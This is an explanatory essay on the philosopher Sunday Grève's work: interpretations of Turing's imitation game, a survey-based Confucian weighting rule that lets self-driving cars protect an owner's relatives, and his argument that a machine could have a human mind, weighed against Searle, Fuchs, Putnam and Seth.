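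Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written widely on Turing, is arguing with Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges rather than with Sunday Grève. Hodges called the game an operational definition of thinking, in which we judge a machine by comparing its performance with a human's. That makes Turing sound like a behaviourist, someone who holds that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways. Proudfoot objects that the game focuses on the interrogator and whether the machine can fool that person. In a 1948 report, Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept", one that depends partly on the observer. On Proudfoot's reading, being intelligent is a little like being red, which depends on how a thing looks to normal people in good light. Sunday Grève could accept this, since a precise definition may mention observers.

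Sunday Grève's disagreement with Juliet Floyd is more fundamental. Floyd, who also defends Wittgenstein's remarks on Gödel, treats the game as a social experiment. She emphasises Turing's idea of a "cultural search" by the whole human community and his interest in the phrases people use. On this view, the game explores how people would come to talk about machines, as well as what machines can do. Turing did predict that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

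Floyd places Turing close to Wittgenstein, whose 1939 Cambridge lectures Turing attended. Wittgenstein later wrote that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate", a fair description of where the 1936 definition came from. *Four myths about Turing’s view of intelligence and his test* likewise rejects the idea that the two men had radically different philosophies of mind.

The imitation game has all the features Sunday Grève finds in Wittgenstein's language-games: it is simple, it includes an activity as well as words, and we can compare it with our own practice. One might therefore expect him to agree with Floyd. But Wittgenstein didn't use the builders' language-game to *define* language, so if the imitation game works the same way, it doesn't define thinking either.

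If the game defines thinking, then either a machine that won it for years by looking up stored replies thinks, or the definition is a bad one. On Floyd's view, we would first have to see what people said once they learned how the machine worked. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing first used the game to argue about whether a machine could think at all, and then to set out a long research project of building a machine that learns. These two uses help explain why both readings find support in the text.

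### A Confucian setting for self-driving cars

Sunday Grève and his Peking colleague Tingting Sui approached the question of whom a self-driving car should save by starting with something very like a poll, a method Turing thought ridiculous for finding out whether machines can think.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A self-driving car with failed brakes could face a similar choice. Many proposals for how the car should choose follow utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, and would save the five. In an American study from 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people approved of cars programmed this way, but many were reluctant to buy one. Sui and Sunday Grève (2024), in *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, concentrate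 on a version they think others have neglected, in which the one person is a member of your family.

They surveyed two groups of 200 people in China through an online platform. The first group read about a trolley and said whether they would pull the switch. The second read about a car and said whether they would buy one that sacrificed one person to save five. Each group went through three scenarios:

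| Who would die to save the five | Would pull the switch | Would buy the car |
|---|---|---|
| One stranger | 66.5% | 58% |
| The respondent | 54% | 42% |
| A family member | 33.5% | 37% |

Respondents also rated how morally acceptable each sacrifice was, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. People in the trolley group rated sacrificing themselves as more acceptable than sacrificing a stranger, though fewer of them were willing to do it. For family, the ratings matched willingness. The fewest people would sacrifice a relative, and this option also got the lowest average rating, 3.31. Sui and Sunday Grève conclude that people regard favouring their family as morally right, not as a weakness.

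The trolley result looks solid, since a fall from 133 people to 67 is too large to be chance. The car result is much less certain. The average rating for sacrificing a relative was 3.96, which is close to neutral. The Chinese text of the car scenarios in the appendix also differs from the English. In the Chinese, the first scenario kills the respondent, the second kills a relative, and the third is about a tram. If that is what people read, nobody in this group answered a question about a stranger, and the last column of the table is mislabelled. The appendix also prints the rating scale in reverse, with 1 as "totally acceptable". The scores were presumably flipped, because otherwise people would have rated a relative's death the most acceptable while being least willing to cause it.

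The rule they propose lets an owner select certain people for extra protection. Each person gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the car adds up the weights of everyone who would survive each manoeuvre and picks the highest total. In their example, a selected person counts 0.9 and anyone else 0.1:

- Swerving kills the relative and saves five strangers: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.
- Staying on course saves the relative and kills the five: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

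So the car stays on course. At these settings, it would also stay on course if there were up to eight strangers. With nine, the totals would be equal and the car would choose at random. With ten, it would sacrifice the relative. If nobody present has extra protection, everyone counts equally and the car behaves much like a utilitarian one.

They call the rule Confucian because Confucian ethics treats familial love (*qīn qīn*) as the root of morality. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, asked whether anyone loves a neighbour's newborn as much as a brother's child. He thought people should start from this natural partiality and extend their love to the rest of society. According to Sui and Sunday Grève, the main Western theories treat partiality as a psychological obstacle to fairness, with the feminist ethics of care as a notable exception. Their rule captures Mencius's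 starting point better than his goal, because nothing in it would make an owner care more about strangers over time.

Sui and Sunday Grève argue that nobody has to become a Confucian to use the setting, in response to the objection that one tradition's ethics shouldn't govern every road user. They credit Confucianism with the idea for historical accuracy, but say utilitarians could have formulated it too. Engineers could combine the rule with other moral systems, and owners could decide how much extra protection to give. They acknowledge that Buddhist and Islamic ethics have yet to be treated in a similar way, and leave open whether such rules should vary by country.

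This deals with the worry about having to *believe* in Confucianism. It does less for the pedestrians, who have families too and are put at risk by a setting that somebody else chose. The authors consider this in a footnote and reply that they take the owner's point of view because car owners have to accept the algorithm. They also suggest that anyone who gives special protection to another person should receive it in return, but that is an arrangement between relatives. Most of the cars a pedestrian meets belong to strangers, and he would count as 0.1 for nearly all of them.

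## The argument that a machine could have a human mind

In 1950 Turing answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. Sunday Grève (2023) argues in *Artificial Forms of Life* that Turing missed an important one. He calls it the biological objection: human mindedness requires being alive, and machines are not alive, so they cannot have it.

Sunday Grève uses "human mindedness" to mean being intelligent, conscious and sentient in precisely the way a human being typically is. Someone can therefore accept the objection and still think that a machine might have a mind of some other kind. He uses "machine" to mean a digital computer, as Turing did, made mostly from non-living materials such as silicon or plastic.

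### Searle, Dreyfus and Fuchs

The American philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI". In *Can Computers Think*, he used it for the view that the brain is just a digital computer and the mind just a program. This view is narrower than the idea that a machine could really have a mind, since a machine might have one for some reason other than its program.

Searle's best-known argument against strong AI is the Chinese room, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates to 1980. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, where people slip Chinese characters under the door. He follows a program for handling the symbols and sends back replies that convince the people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so running a program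 can't be enough for understanding.

Nothing in this story depends on life, but Sunday Grève finds the biological objection as a hidden premise in a later passage, where Searle says that he understands English because he is a certain sort of organism with a certain biological structure. This attribution is open to doubt, because Searle argues in his 1980 article *Minds, brains, and programs* that the only machines that could think are brains and anything else with the same causal powers. That would exclude a lifeless machine only if nothing lifeless could have those powers, which is a further claim.

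The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI would require a formal description of the whole human form of life, and that this may be impossible. Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, says outright that only living beings can feel or think. In his view, the primary function of consciousness is to keep an organism alive, through hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure, and all higher thought depends on this. He adds that machines can't be alive because they lack autopoiesis, the process by which cells continually produce and maintain themselves.

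Sunday Grève argues directly that machines can have human mindedness, rather than attacking either premise. If he is right, one of the premises must be false. Either a mind like ours doesn't require life, or the right sort of machine would be alive, and he doesn't need to say which. He does point out that biologists still disagree about what life is, and that the scientists who introduced autopoiesis in 1972 spoke of "autopoietic machines", but his argument doesn't depend on these points.

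### A pattern that something lifeless could share

Dreyfus, Fuchs and Wittgenstein hold that having a human mind depends on sharing the human form of life. Fuchs adds that only living things can share it. Sunday Grève argues that Wittgenstein rejected this further claim, and cites three passages from the *Investigations*.

In section 281, Wittgenstein says that we can speak of sensation, sight or consciousness only in a living human being or in something that behaves like one. The second case doesn't require the thing to be alive. In section 284, he asks the reader to imagine a stone having sensations, which seems absurd, and then to look at a wriggling fly, where the difficulty disappears. An imagined objector replies that the difference between the living and the dead can't just be how they move. Wittgenstein suggests that here a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. On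 this reading, life isn't something further that has to lie behind sufficiently lifelike behaviour.

In sections 359 and 360, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and remarks that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. He then denies that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical statement. He writes that we say something thinks only if it is human or like a human, though we also say it of dolls and perhaps of ghosts. Sunday Grève concludes that, for Wittgenstein, it makes sense to say that a machine thinks, and that this could be true. The doll example supports only the first of these claims, because a child who says that her doll is thinking makes sense but hasn't found out anything about the doll.

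Lifelike behaviour alone can't be enough for a mind, or a string puppet would have one whenever someone worked it skilfully. The behaviour also needs the right history and surroundings. Suppose someone points at a blue vase and means its shape, not its colour. No single movement or inner process occurs every time people do this. Whether he pointed at the shape depends on what happened before and after, such as whether he had been asking about pottery or paint. Hope also depends on its surroundings. If I sit in my room hoping that a friend will bring me money, one minute of this would no longer be hope if you moved it to a world without money.

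Sunday Grève takes a form of life to be "objectively nothing but a pattern of activity". People abstract the pattern from living beings, but something that isn't alive could still show it, just as a sculptor can carve the shape of a leaf in stone. The stone leaf doesn't photosynthesise, though, and Searle compared what the brain does to photosynthesis. The dispute is about whether a mind is more like the leaf's shape or like photosynthesis.

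### Why dog fear isn't human fear

On Sunday Grève's account, the human pattern is extremely hard for anything non-human to share. Wittgenstein noticed that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. Sunday Grève thinks a dog's fear is a state of its own, which we call fear because it resembles ours. People tend to conclude instead that dogs have no real fear or that they have an imperfect version of ours, and both conclusions treat the dog as a defective human.

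His reason is that each part of a form of life depends on the whole. Someone might train a dog to howl on cue as if it were hurt, but the dog wouldn't be pretending to be in pain as people do, because the rest of what surrounds human pretending would be missing. Language is part of everything people do, so even human seeing and eating belong to a different pattern from that of other animals. He concludes that humans and other animals are "entirely non-likeminded", meaning that they share no mental state of the same quality.

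He says he has only tried to make this view plausible, and it is difficult to believe about pain. A man and a dog who tread on a thorn both yelp and pull the foot away, and their nerves work in much the same way. It isn't clear why the man's ability to talk about the pain afterwards should change how it feels. If every mental state depends on the whole pattern, a medieval monk and a modern banker might not share any either. He allows that "the human form of life" could mean the life of a particular time and place. The banker would then be likeminded with his neighbours but not with the monk.

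He is deliberately strict because he wants to set the highest reasonable standard for having a human mind, one that no known animal meets, and then show that a machine could meet it. He also hopes this will satisfy opponents who want humans to be special.

### Robots nobody noticed

Suppose that human society had always contained about as many humanoid robots as humans, and that for thousands of years nobody could tell them apart. The robots eat, sweat, sleep, get drunk, go through puberty and grow old. Nobody has ever seen a brain, so nobody knows that the robots have something else in their heads, until one day somebody discovers the difference.

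The argument from this story has four steps:

1. In this history, words like "conscious" and "in pain" developed to describe whatever members of the mixed society share. They apply to both groups, and the discovery gives neither group a good reason to stop applying them to the other.
2. Our own words for mental states also developed among people who knew next to nothing about the brain. (Aristotle thought it cooled the blood.)
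3. So our words are, in every way that matters here, the same as theirs, and would apply to such robots too.
4. So a machine could be conscious, intelligent and sentient in precisely the way a human typically is.

Searle would reply that the people in the story have been under an illusion for so long that they have built it into their language. He thought that anyone who opened a lifelike robot's head and found no brain would rightly conclude that it was "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

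Sunday Grève answers with a second story. You are having dinner with your best friend when your friend's head pops open, revealing nothing but wires. Your friend stays calm and begins to explain. Sunday Grève thinks you wouldn't conclude that your friend had never been conscious. He quotes Wittgenstein, who suggests telling yourself that the children playing in the street are mere automata and says the words will either become empty or give you an uncanny feeling.

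This shows that the thought is hard to sustain, which doesn't make it false. Sunday Grève argued in his doctoral thesis that intuitions about complicated and unfamiliar cases are weak evidence, and few cases are less familiar than this one. The story does at least show that Searle can't assume everyone shares his intuition.

### Pain and water

The step from the robots' history to ours is the doubtful one. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H2O. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a different chemical that looks and tastes exactly like water. He argued that this liquid isn't water, and wouldn't have been water even in 1750, when nobody could have told the difference. The word already referred to whatever the samples around us were made of, much as a name, on Kripke's account, refers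 to its bearer regardless of what speakers believe.

"Pain" might work like this, referring to some biological state that people were in when they cried out, even if they had never heard of nerves. In the mixed history, people learned the word from both sorts of body, so it would cover both, as "jade" covers two different minerals. We learned our word only from bodies with brains, so the two words could differ in meaning even though the people who developed them were equally ignorant.

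Sunday Grève considers part of this objection. He grants that our psychological words have probably only ever referred to beings with brains, but says they could still apply to beings we didn't know about. People extended the word "clock" from pendulum clocks to quartz ones without trouble, but on Putnam's account "water" can't be extended in this way. The question is whether "pain" is more like "clock" or "water".

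He also discusses how people learn the word. When a child is hurt and cries, adults teach the child to say that it hurts. Since they teach the word through behaviour that anyone can observe, he infers, as Wittgenstein did, that it refers to something publicly accessible. He concludes that people who share a language already assume they are likeminded, which is his answer to the problem of other minds. But parents also teach "water" by pointing at things anyone can see, and water still has a hidden nature.

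A better reason to separate the two words is that something could look exactly like water without being water, but nothing could feel exactly like pain without being pain. This weakens the link between pain and any particular chemistry. It also means that the robots are in pain only if they feel something, and we can't learn whether they do from the history of a word.

Sunday Grève himself raises the worry that he may have shown only what our concepts allow, not what is really possible. He replies that these are the only concepts of mind we have, so any inquiry has to start from them. He also thinks that they have held up over time and that no better theory is available. Since they might still be flawed, he sometimes says only that machines can "probably" meet whatever having a human mind requires. He accepts that scientists may discover that it requires life or a human brain, though they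 may also discover that a suitable machine can be alive or use a brain.

That is a fair concession, but the argument doesn't give a probability. It better supports another of his claims, that we would have the same reasons for believing in a robot's mind as in a neighbour's, as long as we couldn't tell them apart without opening their heads. Once we have opened them, I have an extra reason to believe in my neighbour's mind, because he is built like me. The robots could say the same about each other, and Sunday Grève would conclude that neither side should trust this reasoning. But that assumes the robots have minds to reason with.

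Even if the argument succeeds, it covers very few machines, as Sunday Grève intends. A robot has to share human weaknesses, including our slow thinking and poor memory, which excludes superhuman machines. Chatbots are excluded because they have no body. He grants that people are much more likely to build care robots whose lives closely resemble ours without being the same, though he expects human enhancement and the demand for new technology to make human and robot lives more alike. His argument shows only that a chatbot wouldn't have a human mind, and leaves open whether it could have another kind. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, also draws on the later Wittgenstein, but asks whether it could ever make sense to call agents built from language models conscious, given that what they do can look like mere role play.

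### Bias as an explanation

Sunday Grève thinks so many people agree with Searle because of a mixture of ignorance and emotional bias. Turing had described a "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines can't think because the consequences would be dreadful, and said it called for consolation more than refutation. Sunday Grève thinks the biological objection may be a version of this. People once denied full minds to other sexes and races, then to other species, and more recently to plants and slime moulds. He calls the last stage, the exclusion of non-living things, "bioism".

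He acknowledges that a biased belief may still be true, so the diagnosis of bias can't replace an argument, and he offers one. But he also uses bias to explain away the intuition Searle relies on, which is fair only if his argument succeeds without that explanation. The historical pattern adds little support. People were wrong about race because those they excluded had the same kinds of minds, and we don't know whether machines do. One could extend the pattern to thermostats, but that wouldn't show that thermostats think.

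The British neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people also have the opposite bias and are too ready to see consciousness in machines. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he points out that few people wonder whether AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it is built rather like a chatbot that doesn't talk.

### Strawberries and a new nervous system

Sunday Grève and Yu give general readers a different argument. They begin with Turing's remark that someone might build a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream, though any attempt would be "idiotic". They infer that he thought machines could be conscious, since nothing can really enjoy strawberries without being conscious. Turing thought a machine's inability to enjoy them mattered because it would make friendship between people and machines more difficult. In their view, he was wrong to expect that nobody would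 put much effort into giving machines such human traits, as the demand for chatbots and domestic robots has shown.

Sunday Grève and Yu begin with a person who is already conscious, because nobody knows how to build consciousness from scratch. Surgeons can connect an artificial limb to the nervous system in both directions, so that the wearer can move it and feel where it is. Sunday Grève and Yu argue that the nervous system is part of what makes up a person's consciousness, and that the wearer's nervous system now extends into the limb. They conclude that a machine is already part of somebody's consciousness.

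They then imagine Thesea, a young woman a century from now with a degenerative disease of the nervous system. Surgeons replace the system one small part at a time, leaving her time to adapt between operations. Eventually nothing of the original system is left, and she is a conscious machine. They say that anyone who disagrees has to explain where the process would go wrong.

The step about the limb is questionable. Many amputees feel a limb that is no longer there, which suggests that the brain can produce the experience without it. The artificial limb may cause sensations without being part of what feels them, just as a doorbell makes someone hear a ring without being part of the hearer. If so, we can learn little about replacing brains from replacing limbs.

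Seth says where replacement would fail when he criticises a similar argument associated with the philosopher David Chalmers. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste produced by their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism too. He concludes that nobody could replace even one neuron perfectly. But Thesea's implants don't have to be perfect. They only have to keep her conscious, and she has therapy and time to adapt. This avoids Seth's objection, but if the implants change how her brain works, we can no longer argue that she stays conscious because everything works as before.

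### Seth's case for life

Seth's essay, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for essays in English, argues for the opposite view but is not a reply to Sunday Grève. Seth argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean separation between what it does and what it is made of. A program stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years, while a living brain has to keep itself going from moment to moment. Brains may also depend on continuous or random processes that a digital computer can only approximate.

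Seth's positive proposal resembles Fuchs's. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. It does this for the inside of the body as well, because its main function is to keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks that moods and emotions are how these predictions feel, and that the process extends to the metabolism of each cell. In his view, a computer could simulate all this, but the simulation would not produce feelings.

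The rainstorm comparison is a good answer to someone who hopes to upload a brain to a computer. It is less effective against the robots in Sunday Grève's argument, whose bodies really digest food and need it. They lack a living brain, and Seth would have to show that this matters. He says he has no knock-down argument that it does, and that his position is a minority view.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's longer academic version of the case, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, Sunday Grève could accept that consciousness needs them and include them in the robots his argument describes.

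Eric Schwitzgebel's challenge in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* gives Sunday Grève's argument more support. Schwitzgebel supposes that two systems are alike in everything psychologically important, including learning, language and long-term planning, but that only one is conscious. Consciousness would then make no difference to any of these abilities. Anyone who denies that the undetected robots are conscious faces the same problem, since the robots would have fallen in love, raised families and argued about philosophy for thousands of years without consciousness. It is possible that consciousness makes no difference to such things, but it would be strange.

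In 2023 Sunday Grève predicted that the biological objection would attract more attention, and it has. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness, including the claim that consciousness requires being part of a living system. Most specialists don't think this rules machines out. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 people, the median estimate of the probability that a computer could in principle have subjective experience was 90 per cent. Respondents cited gradual replacement as a reason in favour and a possible need for a biological substrate as a reason against. They were estimating the chance of any experience at all, which requires much less than a human mind.

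Sunday Grève has since written a second paper on the subject, *The biological objection against strong AI*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Inquiry*. The paper keeps the objection in the same form but concentrates on its nature and significance. It also adds the Oxford philosopher John Lucas to the objection's supporters. Lucas is a surprising choice because he is best known for arguing in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the mind isn't a machine, an argument about proof in which he doesn't mention metabolism. Neither paper seems to have received a published reply so far.
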